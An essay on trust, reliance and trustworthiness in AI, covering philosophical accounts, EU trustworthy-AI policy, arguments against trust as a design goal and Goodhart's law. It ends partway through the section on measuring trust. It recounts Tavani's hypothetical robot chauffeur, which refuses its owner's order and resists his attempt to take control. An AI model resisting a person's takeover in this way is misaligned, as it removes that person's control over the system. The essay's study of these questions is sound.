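# Trust and trustworthiness as targets of AI safety work

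## What is the difference between trust, reliance and trustworthiness?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system, or on the organisation behind it, when something is at risk and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system or organisation that would justify depending on it for a stated task. Either can change without the other. A company can make a chatbot sound more confident without correcting its mistakes, and users may then trust it more. The company can also halve the number of mistakes without users noticing.

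Trust and trustworthiness are both common terms in AI research and policy. The European Commission's guidelines for "trustworthy AI" treat trustworthiness as a precondition for people to develop and use the technology. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), computer scientists build systems in ways they hope will win trust and so increase uptake. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to show users why a system gave the answer it did, often name user trust as a main goal. The central question is whether work meant to raise trust in AI tends to improve how reliable the systems look more than how reliable they are. Answering it requires a way to observe trust and trustworthiness separately.

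### Five terms

People rely on a system when they act on its output, whatever their attitude to it. A commuter with only one bus route relies on the bus company but may have no faith in it. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, distinguishes the two by willingness, since circumstances can force a person to rely on something, whereas trusting is always willing. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that when people have no alternative to something, their use of it is poor evidence of whether they trust it. Drinking tap water is some evidence of trust, because people who seriously mistrust it can boil it or buy bottled water. Counts of AI users call for the same caution, since some users have an employer who told them to use the tool.

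People can also trust a machine without using it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), one of the two papers that AI researchers most often cite for a definition of trust, describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study that found the opposite mismatch. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their own judgements by similar amounts after advice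 from either.

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. It is one part of trustworthiness. Faulkner discusses the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could rely on his daily walk as they could rely on a clock. Kant did not take the walk for their benefit, and they did not suppose that he did, so Faulkner sees this as reliability without trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an employer who dependably treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them nearby to fantasise about. The women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. His reason matters in practice as well as morally, because it determines how he will behave once treating them well no longer serves it. Some philosophers conclude from cases like these that people can rely on machines but never trust them, though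 people do treat AI systems as things to be trusted or distrusted.

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of trustworthiness, based on whatever cues they can see. A traveller, for example, may judge a restaurant's kitchen by its tablecloths. As Everett and colleagues point out, people form impressions of competence and character from very little information, and irrelevant features such as good looks mislead them. They carry these habits over to AI, so engineers may build a safe and reliable system and still be unable to program trust into it. Perceived trustworthiness also does not fully determine how much a person will trust. Two people who think equally well of the restaurant may decide differently about eating there, because one is more trusting by temperament or has more to lose from food poisoning.

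### Grounds for trusting someone

Most psychological work on trust in AI goes back to a model of trust between colleagues. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Under this definition, cooperation that depends on outside control doesn't count as trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, and they avoid bringing him bad news because of it.

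This definition treats trust as an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two: a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The same fairly favourable opinion of a translation program might lead someone to use it for a menu but refuse to use it for a contract.

Mayer and colleagues propose three grounds on which one person finds another trustworthy. The first is ability, meaning skill in some particular domain; a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its data and keep him away from its customers. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not amount to integrity, because a party devoted to profit at all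 costs may be perfectly consistent. The three can vary separately, as the choice of a mentor shows. A senior manager may be able and honest but have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then hesitate to tell her about a mistake. A kind manager who doesn't understand the organisation could pass the story to the wrong person and wreck a career. (Aristotle had a similar list, as Mayer and colleagues remark in a footnote: a speaker persuades by seeming to have intelligence, character and goodwill.)

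Ability applies easily to software. The other two grounds, benevolence and integrity, need some translation, and researchers on automation usually speak of a machine's process and purpose, roughly how it works and what its designers built it to do. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, report the standard matching, in which performance corresponds to ability, while process and purpose correspond to benevolence and integrity. The match is loose, but it covers qualities that accuracy figures leave out. Everett and colleagues note that a system can be highly capable and deceptive, or reliable and unethical, so a high score on a test of skill is evidence about ability but little evidence about benevolence or integrity.

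### O'Neill's argument against "more trust"

If trustworthiness has several parts and varies from task to task, it is unclear what a general call for more trust means. O'Neill's TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* starts from this difficulty. When people are asked whether they trust fishmongers or primary school teachers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" O'Neill would trust one teacher she knows to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls discard these distinctions and report an average.

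O'Neill's main example is Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose investment business was exposed in 2008 as an enormous fraud. His clients trusted him too much, and if a campaign had raised public confidence in fund managers the year before, he could only have received more money. O'Neill calls more trust a "stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, which she calls "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

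The value of trust depends on the trustworthiness of whoever receives it, so people have to judge trustworthiness first. O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability, and notes that some of her friends are competent and honest but too forgetful to be relied on to post a letter. She argues that nobody can "rebuild" trust directly, because trust is something other people give. Those who want to be trusted can become trustworthy and then provide usable evidence that they are. For example, the shop where she buys her socks will take them back without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, and the offer is good evidence because a shop with bad socks would lose money on it.

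The argument still leaves room for trust. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill insists that no system of checks is complete, so people must trust someone at some point. There is also an exception, which philosophers call "therapeutic trust", where trust comes first and may help to produce trustworthiness. For example, parents sometimes leave teenagers alone in the house, knowing they may well abuse the privilege, in the hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. Trusting a young company might have a similar effect, but trusting a finished piece of software is unlikely to.

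A harder problem is how people without expertise can judge trustworthiness. They usually go by what others think. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill accepts that consumer rankings can help people place trust, but only if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. An AI service that its developer keeps revising under the same name is not obviously standardised.

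### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) addresses more formally what a system is trusted to do. In its account, a person who trusts an AI system always trusts it to keep some "contract", a stated or unstated commitment about how it will behave. The idea derives from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who held that to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and will meet it. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the same contract if she perceives it as able to do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She cannot trust it in this sense unless she sees some risk, which is why Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

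Contracts can cover privacy, equal treatment of different groups, resistance to attack or many other things. They also depend on context. For example, a medical classifier may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on patients with unusual features.

Even "trust that the model is correct" is more specific than it sounds. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a system that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than a coin. To put figures on their example, suppose it is right about 90 per cent of one kind of loan applicant and 10 per cent of another, in equal numbers. The overall accuracy of 50 per cent is no use to a loan officer on its own, but an officer who knows the pattern can follow the system for the first kind of applicant and disregard it for the second, because she trusts her knowledge of where it succeeds.

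In the second half of the account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface to illustrate this. Well-funded products tend to have both attractive interfaces and good models, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If a user trusts the predictions because of the interface, her trust would stay the same even if someone ruined the model. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent, although in that case it won't let her down unless the model changes.

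The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system before and after changing how trustworthy it actually is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

This is much better than asking people how much they trust a product, since either cause can produce a high answer. But trust can respond to changes in a system and still be too high throughout. Suppose a user treats a system that is right 70 per cent of the time as if it were right 95 per cent of the time, and lowers her estimate to 90 when the true figure falls to 60. Her trust is partly warranted but badly calibrated, meaning that its level does not match what the system can do. Many experiments study how closely people achieve calibrated trust. Usage of these terms varies.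 Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers use "calibrated" for the kind of trust they call "warranted", and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust".

### The four combinations

Since people may trust a system or not, and the system may be trustworthy for the task or not, there are four possible outcomes.

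| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They get the benefit of a sound system | Misuse: they act on its errors |
| **People do not trust it** | Disuse: they lose the benefit of a sound system | They avoid the harm |

Lee and See give real cases of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the gains the equipment could have brought. Misuse tends to produce more memorable disasters, while disuse is harder to see because lost benefits don't lead to accident reports.

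The table also shows that a general rise in trust would turn disuse into benefit where a system is sound, and sensible refusal into misuse where it is unsound. Whether the result is good overall depends on how many systems are sound and how bad each error is. Suppose that a person gains one unit by depending on a sound system and loses ten by depending on an unsound one. Persuading people to use systems they would otherwise refuse then does more good than harm, on average, only if more than ten in eleven of those systems are sound, or about 91 per cent. If the gain and loss are equal, the threshold falls to half. Improving an unsound system helps whatever the proportion of sound systems, at least where people already use it.

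Real cases don't always fit the table neatly, because trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. A person may also have no view of a system, which is different from distrusting it. Peters and Visser emphasize this difference. They argue that to prevent misuse, people need to be able to identify reasons for not relying on AI in a given case, and that being less willing to rely on it is not enough. They therefore recommend a "healthy" distrust alongside trust, and recommend that researchers measure both.

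### Outputs, systems, developers and regulators

People who say they trust AI may be trusting different things. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of an AI program may trust a particular output, such as that a shadow is a tumour. She may also trust the program to perform well over the coming year on patients like hers, the developer to disclose the faults it discovers, and the regulator to have examined the program properly before approving it. These are different expectations, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. For example, a program with an excellent record can be wrong about a particular scan, and an honest developer can publish careful reports about a poor product.

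Mayer's three grounds suit developers and regulators better than they suit software, because the people who run these organisations can have motives and principles. For example, a developer may be very capable but have little interest in its users' welfare, while a regulator may have good intentions but lack the staff to test what it approves.

Most users cannot examine a model themselves, so their trust in it depends on someone else's judgement. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "by proxy". They point out that the expert who vouches for a system need not trust it, since she may have nothing at stake in its decisions, and that whether to believe her is a matter of trust between people. O'Neill asks whether we can trust auditors, examiners and the police, whose job is to check on others. Each checker may need checking in turn, and she does not think this regress has a final answer. By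 the causal test, though, a regulator's approval can give users warranted trust in a system only if the regulator would have rejected a worse one.

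## Should anyone try to raise trust in AI?

Governments and companies that set out to raise trust in AI usually do so because they want people to use it. Their reasoning, the adoption argument, fits into three lines:

1. AI brings its benefits only if people use it.
2. People use only what they trust.
3. Therefore, anyone who wants the benefits should build trust in AI.

The argument for raising trust is plausible in some cases. If neither doctors nor patients believe an excellent diagnostic program, they are unlikely to follow its recommendations, even when doing so would make the patients healthier. Driverless cars will not replace ordinary ones if the public is afraid to get into them. O'Neill's complaint that "more trust" ignores who deserves it is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but it does not show where the reasoning goes wrong.

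### The argument in European policy

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member panel set up by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system reaches its decisions). The group derived seven requirements from these principles, covering human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reports that the group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems in which it operates.

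The guidelines describe trustworthiness as a precondition for people to use AI. The Commission repeated the point in a White Paper a year later, writing that "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake" (quoted in Bareis, *The trustification of AI*, 2024). The White Paper proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to bring this about. The AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, has purposes that include improving the functioning of the internal market and promoting the uptake of "human centric and ..." AI.

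Read strictly, these documents call for trustworthy systems and leave trust to follow. The adoption argument then also has to assume that people will notice that the systems have become trustworthy and respond by trusting them. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) questions this assumption. Frameworks for trustworthy AI seem to assume that once developers have met a list of requirements, people will trust the systems and become enthusiastic customers. But meeting the requirements doesn't settle whether people will trust a system, which is a question for psychologists, or whether they should. For example, a bank's credit-scoring program might meet every requirement, and an applicant whom banks have treated badly before might still distrust it. She might be right to, if her real worry is what the bank will do with the score and the list covers only the program.

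Bareis also complains that the EU's rules never define trust. He finds that the AI Act uses trust mainly as a selling point for European AI, and that the official reasoning is slightly circular: AI under EU rules is trustworthy because it is under EU rules. Whether the Act's conformity checks can support that claim depends on how strictly companies and outside assessors carry them out.

The harshest criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group. In an op-ed written the week the guidelines appeared, and excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the text a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. He thought the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. His account of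 the negotiations deserves some weight because he took part in them. But a commercial motive does not make the requirements bad. If a company tests its software on a wider range of patients because it hopes to sell more of it, the software may still improve.

### Does AI bring benefits only if people use it?

Somebody has to use a system before it can do any good, but the users are often not the people who benefit. For example, cities use AI to reduce congestion, and drivers can benefit from the smoother traffic without knowing that AI is involved. The city adopts the system only if its engineers trust it, so a public campaign to raise trust in AI would make no difference.

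Other people are subject to AI whether they trust it or not. COMPAS is a program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court decides whether to use it, but the defendant may receive too harsh a sentence if it overestimates the risk, and other people may come to harm if it underestimates the risk. Ryan makes the general point that people who choose not to delegate tasks to AI are still vulnerable to its effects. These systems will run without their trust, but it may matter politically, since voters can object to a system they cannot refuse individually.

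The claim that AI brings benefits only if people use it also leaves out the harm that use can do. In tests, some programs that check photographs for skin cancer have distinguished cancerous from harmless marks about as well as clinicians, and in many cases better. Some have also performed significantly worse on dark skin, because the images used to train and test them can under-represent some groups of patients. A patient with pale skin who refuses such a program may be giving up a more accurate diagnosis, but a patient with dark skin may be wise to refuse it. A campaign that raised every patient's trust equally would therefore endanger some patients while helping others.

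### Do people use only what they trust?

Surveys have long shown unease about AI, and promoters of adoption tend to see this as an obstacle. Ryan cites two such surveys. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 979 technology experts, developers, business leaders and activists, 63 per cent expected AI to leave people better off and 37 per cent did not. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by the investment firm Blumberg Capital, half said they were fearful about AI.

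Both surveys predate the chatbots through which most people now encounter AI, and neither tests whether people use only what they trust. The Pew respondents were forecasting. The fear reported in the other survey is different from distrust, since a translator may fear AI because she thinks it does her job well. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they trust a particular tool for a particular task, how often they use it for that task, and whether they have a choice. If many distrusted the tool but chose to use it anyway, the claim would be false as it stands.

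Trust may also come after use. Ryan remarks that people lacked confidence in telephones, trains, printing and steamships when these were new, and he takes this as a sign that low confidence in AI could rise too. But nervous passengers may equally have boarded trains because they needed to travel, and become less nervous because the trains usually arrived. If so, experience of a working railway produced the trust, and a government that wants people to adopt a technology should concentrate on making its early use safe.

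People can also use things they do not trust when something else protects them. Savers put money into banks they know almost nothing about, partly because the state insures their deposits. Some ethicists who study public trust in AI would also rather see strong laws that make it safe for people to rely on the technology, and they expect that trust could develop from there. Bareis notes that people with perfect knowledge of their technology and perfect control over it would not need trust. Refunds, liability rules and the ability to reverse a decision give people some of that control.

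A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. When people are free to choose whether to use a system and nothing else protects them, distrust makes them less likely to use it. This is probably true of many medical and financial uses of AI. Trust is therefore one route to adoption, alongside legal protection and safe early experience.

### Zanotti's case against trust as a goal

Even where more trust would lead to more use, a developer can "build trust" by correcting a system's faults and publishing the evidence, or by leaving the faults alone and improving the impression the system makes. The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that responsible AI design should aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a consultancy's digest of the article, sets out his three arguments.

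He first argues from psychology that many influences on trust are contextual or non-rational and may have little to do with whether a system is trustworthy, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that anyone has improved the system. But distrust is subject to the same influences. Films about murderous robots may put a patient off a sound diagnostic program, and leaving her opinion alone would not make it more rational. The argument is therefore a reason not to use trust as a measure of success, but it gives no reason to leave mistaken distrust uncorrected.

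Zanotti also considers some widely used strategies for fostering trust ethically questionable and hard to reconcile with the aim of trustworthy AI. A thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani, which Ryan recounts, suggests how one such strategy can go wrong. Tavani imagines installing a human-like robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot", in his self-driving car to put his mind at ease. His wife needs to reach hospital urgently, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take over. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that the robot could not have done otherwise, given its software, and that he may have trusted it too much.

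The robot's human-like appearance did not affect how the car drove, but it may have led him to expect the robot to make an exception, as a human chauffeur would. A manufacturer might also raise trust without misleading its customers, by publishing the car's accident record and stating plainly that the car will never run a red light. Zanotti's objection therefore rules out certain methods of raising trust, but developers could still use honest ones.

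His remaining argument is that trust may lead people to rely on systems without checking them, although the risks are often significant and in many cases unknown. Some philosophers of medicine define trust in AI as this kind of unchecked reliance. On their account, a doctor who starts using a diagnostic program merely relies on it while she compares its results with her own and listens to colleagues' experience of it. She comes to trust it when she stops gathering such information and keeps relying on it. On this definition, a campaign to raise doctors' trust in a program would be trying to make them stop checking it.

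*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a similar view of trust but reaches a more moderate conclusion. It describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person no longer asks whether someone or something is performing its function. People can have this attitude toward AI, and it is useful because nobody can question everything. But trusting is always risky, so the paper concludes that people should remain vigilant and never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is.

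Trust in AI might help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 tumours, and a program working alone finds 90. They miss different tumours, so a doctor who uses the program but still checks it finds 95.

| The doctor's trust in the program | Tumours found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Low: she ignores it | 80 |
| Moderate: she uses it and checks it | 95 |
| High: she accepts whatever it reports | 90 |

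Persuading the doctor to use the program saves 15 patients from a missed diagnosis, but then persuading her to trust it completely reduces that number to 10. A hospital that measured only how much its doctors trusted the program would record both changes as improvements.

Checking takes time, though, and saving time is a large part of why people delegate tasks. Bareis points out that being able to trust others and give up control lets people save their resources or use them elsewhere. Zanotti's advice is easiest to follow when an institution does the checking. For example, a hospital could compare the program's results with biopsies every month so that individual patients would not have to. The patients would still need to trust the hospital to do this properly.

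### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers object to applying the vocabulary of trust to AI at all. Metzinger called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that an untrustworthy company or government could use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively. Certifying an AI system would not show the public whether its owner is trustworthy.

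Ryan gives the fullest version of the objection. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, and is vulnerable to what he does. All of this can be true when she trusts an AI. But she may also feel betrayed if he lets her down, and she assumes he is motivated by goodwill towards her (on "affective" accounts of trust) or by a commitment to do what he ought to do (on "normative" accounts). For example, we want a friend to keep a secret because he cares about us, not because he would get into trouble for telling.

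Ryan argues that AI meets neither the betrayal condition nor the motive condition for trust. We are disappointed when the lift at work is out of order or the dog tears up the sofa, but we would be wrong to feel betrayed. A programmer can make a machine imitate an emotional reaction, but nothing matters to the machine, so it cannot be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. It also makes no sense to blame it.

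Another account, the "rational" one, treats trust as only predicting what someone will do and weighing the benefits and drawbacks. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan denies that it describes trust. Following O'Neill, he points to amnesties and peace treaties, in which people trust others who have broken their trust before. He concludes that trust must be more than a forecast based on someone's record. Such a forecast is enough for reliance, which he thinks is all we can have towards AI.

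Ryan's main practical worry is about responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that if a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car acted on its own. He fears that calling the car trustworthy makes this excuse easier, because it treats the car as the party that failed. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* raises the same concern, arguing that if people assign responsibilities to things that cannot bear them, the social arrangements that hold someone accountable will deteriorate.

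Ryan applies this even to mixed networks of people and machines. Tavani and Jeff Buechner hold that a person can trust such a network as a whole, including its artificial agents. Ryan answers with the example of eBay. Customers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest relevant products, but it is the company, or the people who work there, that they trust to deal fairly with them and protect them from fraud.

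The fear about responsibility is reasonable, but so far it is mostly a prediction. Ryan himself observed that makers of self-driving cars were accepting responsibility for them, when the phrase "trustworthy AI" was already widespread.

### Replies on behalf of trustworthy machines

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* replies that Ryan applies standards from relations between people to AI without showing that they are appropriate for it. Other accounts of trust, such as the contract-based one, do not require motives.

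*(E)-Trust and Its Function* offers the justification that this reply requires. It argues that people developed the concept of trust because trust helps them overcome their vulnerability to one another. Trust can do this only if those who receive it respond to being trusted. Animals and institutions may be able to do so, but AI systems built for specific tasks cannot. The paper concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and answer for what they do.

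This gives a reason to care whether the trusted party responds, so the disagreement is about more than a word. It also makes the objection depend on what AI systems can do. Ryan, too, limited his argument to AI built for particular tasks and set general-purpose AI aside as speculative. If a current chatbot answers more carefully when a user says that a life is at stake, it is responding to what the user said. Ryan would say this is not enough, because the chatbot does not care about the user. Someone who wants only the protection that responsiveness brings might be satisfied if the chatbot dependably gave the more careful answer.

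Another reply defines trustworthiness without reference to psychology. On this function-based account, something is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. A thing is more trustworthy for a given task the closer it comes to having the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations in that task. When people call something trustworthy without qualification, they mean that it comes close enough for the purposes at hand.

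On this account, a thing's function can come from what its designer intended or from the benefits that things of its type have brought in the past, which help to explain why such things still exist. A knife has the function of cutting on both counts, because its maker intended it to cut and earlier knives were useful for cutting.

The two sources can conflict. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the most common tumours. The program does what its design specifies, yet nobody would call it trustworthy. The function-based account explains this by giving history priority over design. People continue to build cancer-detection programs because such programs find tumours, so any program of that type ought to find them, whatever its designer intended.

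The account also gives a reason to include a property on a list of requirements or leave it out. A program that scores loan applications should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know what to change. A diagnostic program may not need to give patients as detailed an explanation, since most could not follow it.

The weakness of this account is that a system can fulfil its function perfectly and still work against the person who relies on it. An app whose function, by both design and history, is to keep gamblers betting would count as trustworthy even though it ruins them. One proposed repair derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. The gambling app would then count as untrustworthy, but someone would first have to decide how the practice ought to work, and they could not determine that by examining the software.

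Other defenders of the term argue that people need it for more than reliability. In the EU guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack fall under one of the seven requirements. The rest cover matters like fairness and human oversight, which "reliable" describes poorly. The defenders therefore propose a notion of trust in AI that is separate from trust between people but shares some features with it. In both cases, reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and ethical constraints give some assurance to people who are at risk and cannot be certain what will happen. This notion does not require the machine to have goodwill. One could object that "reliable" can be extended to cover fairness, which would avoid any suggestion that the machine is responsible for its conduct.

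### What the dispute changes in practice

The dispute has little effect on the adoption argument. If Ryan is right, the argument's supporters can replace "trust" with "willingness to rely". Their claim is then that people use only what they are willing to rely on, which is nearly true by definition where people have a choice. Their conclusion becomes that developers should make people more willing to rely on AI, and O'Neill's question about who deserves that reliance still applies.

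The two sides also want many of the same things. Ryan wants developers held accountable for the harm their systems cause, and the guidelines he criticises include accountability as a requirement. If "trustworthy" describes only a system's properties, a machine can be trustworthy without having motives, and its developers are still responsible for those properties.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) recommends speaking of "reliable AI" and keeping "trust" for relations between beings with agency. That wording would prevent people from mistaking a machine for a responsible party, but a regulator who asked only for reliable AI might approve a loan program that is accurate overall and unfair to a minority of applicants.

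That work also warns that patients who come to rely on AI instead of human clinicians for important medical decisions may lose opportunities for trusting relationships. A hospital that thinks of its software as another trustworthy member of staff could easily overlook this loss. It would be more likely to ask who will talk to the patient if it thought of the software as reliable equipment.

Arguments about vocabulary may have little effect on usage. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* accepts the criticisms of the term but predicts that people will keep using it. It suggests that scholars pay more attention to how trust forms in a democracy and to what distrust reveals about power. In the case of a welfare office, they would ask why benefit claimants distrust the office rather than whether its software can be trustworthy.

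### The cost of distrust

Defenders of trust as a goal reply, with good reason, that unjustified distrust also does harm. In the tumour example, a doctor who ignores the program misses 15 tumours that she would have found by using it and checking it. Her caution harms her patients, who will probably never know. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* treats both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust as ways people should not engage with medical AI. Campaigning only against misplaced trust may push doctors and patients into misplaced distrust.

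Bareis describes how distrust harms society as a whole. It ruins reputations and destroys economic and social capital, and once it becomes endemic, everyone affected by it loses. After the worst AI scandals, users feel betrayed and reject the applications. Providers face boycotts, money is wasted, and the public begins to doubt whether the government can regulate the technology.

He draws on general theories of trust and gives no figure for AI. Some of these losses also result from the original failure. If an application discriminated against the people it was supposed to serve, their refusal to use it prevents further harm and should not count as a loss from distrust. To measure the harm from unjustified distrust, researchers would have to find systems that were sound for the people who refused them, and compare those people's outcomes with those of similar people who accepted.

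Even if the harm is great, it does not follow that anyone should try to raise trust in general. A more selective approach would be for the developer of a skin-cancer program to publish its accuracy separately for each skin tone. Patients with pale skin who had refused the program for no good reason would then have grounds to change their minds, while patients with dark skin would have grounds to hold back until the developer had improved it. Average trust might go up or down, but more patients would make the right choice.

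Distrust can also be useful. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* reports that researchers once treated distrust as the opposite of trust but increasingly regard it as a separate attitude, which can prevent misbehaviour if it works through proper oversight. A person can trust and distrust the same thing in different respects. For example, a radiologist might trust a program to find fractures but distrust it on patients with metal implants, and doing both would make her a better user of it. Bareis thinks that citizens who express distrust can act as a watchdog by drawing attention to badly executed systems and empty rhetoric.

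This bears on the defenders' other main reply, that the public's demand for trustworthy AI pushes developers to earn trust. Ryan describes something like this among the makers of self-driving cars, who accepted responsibility for their vehicles and introduced strict quality checks to reduce harm during testing. He considered this fairly effective, despite incidents such as a fatal crash involving a Tesla Model S in 2016. How often such pressure improves products depends on what customers and regulators can observe. The pressure also exists only while people are willing to withhold their trust, so a company that can win its customers' confidence with advertising has less reason to pay for quality checks.

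## How can a trust target divert effort from reliability to appearance?

Suppose a company tells the team behind its AI assistant to raise user trust, and measures trust with a monthly survey. The team can correct the assistant's mistakes or improve its tone and layout, and it has reason to choose whichever raises the score more for the same effort. If users can't easily check the answers, improving tone and layout may well raise the score more, so even an honest team has reason to favor appearance over reliability.

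### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, a general version of this problem in economics, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart formulated it from British experience after 1971, when the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the audit of British universities, which examined their provision for education more than the education itself.

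Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart's law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The link between trust and reliability could be one of these. When nobody is trying to raise trust, the more reliable of two assistants may well earn more of it, because its users run into fewer mistakes. A manager who sees this pattern might reasonably use trust to measure reliability, but the pattern may then weaken because the team starts working on trust directly.

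Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. The mildest requires only that the measure be inexact. A trust score reflects reliability plus other influences, such as a pleasant voice, so a buyer who picks the assistant with the highest score is partly selecting for those influences. If reliability and the other influences vary independently and by equal amounts, an assistant that scores 20 points above average on trust will typically be only 10 points above average in reliability, though this is still better than the buyer would typically do by choosing at random.

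A relationship can also hold over the ordinary range and fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a confident tone might correlate with accuracy among ordinary assistants but not in one that its developers have tuned to sound as confident as possible.

Another failure occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises her pupils' grades by altering them. Lastly, the people whose work the measure is meant to guide may have goals of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A team whose bonus depends on a trust survey is in a similar position, though its methods may be legitimate.

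*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the harm from optimizing for a measure depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are common enough compared with large differences in the goal itself, strong selection for the measure picks out mostly error, and further effort is useless. If the gaps are still more extreme, further effort makes results on the goal worse. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful when people optimize for it, since the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Predicting the effect of a trust target therefore requires knowing what else the team could spend its time on.

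### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the test answers.

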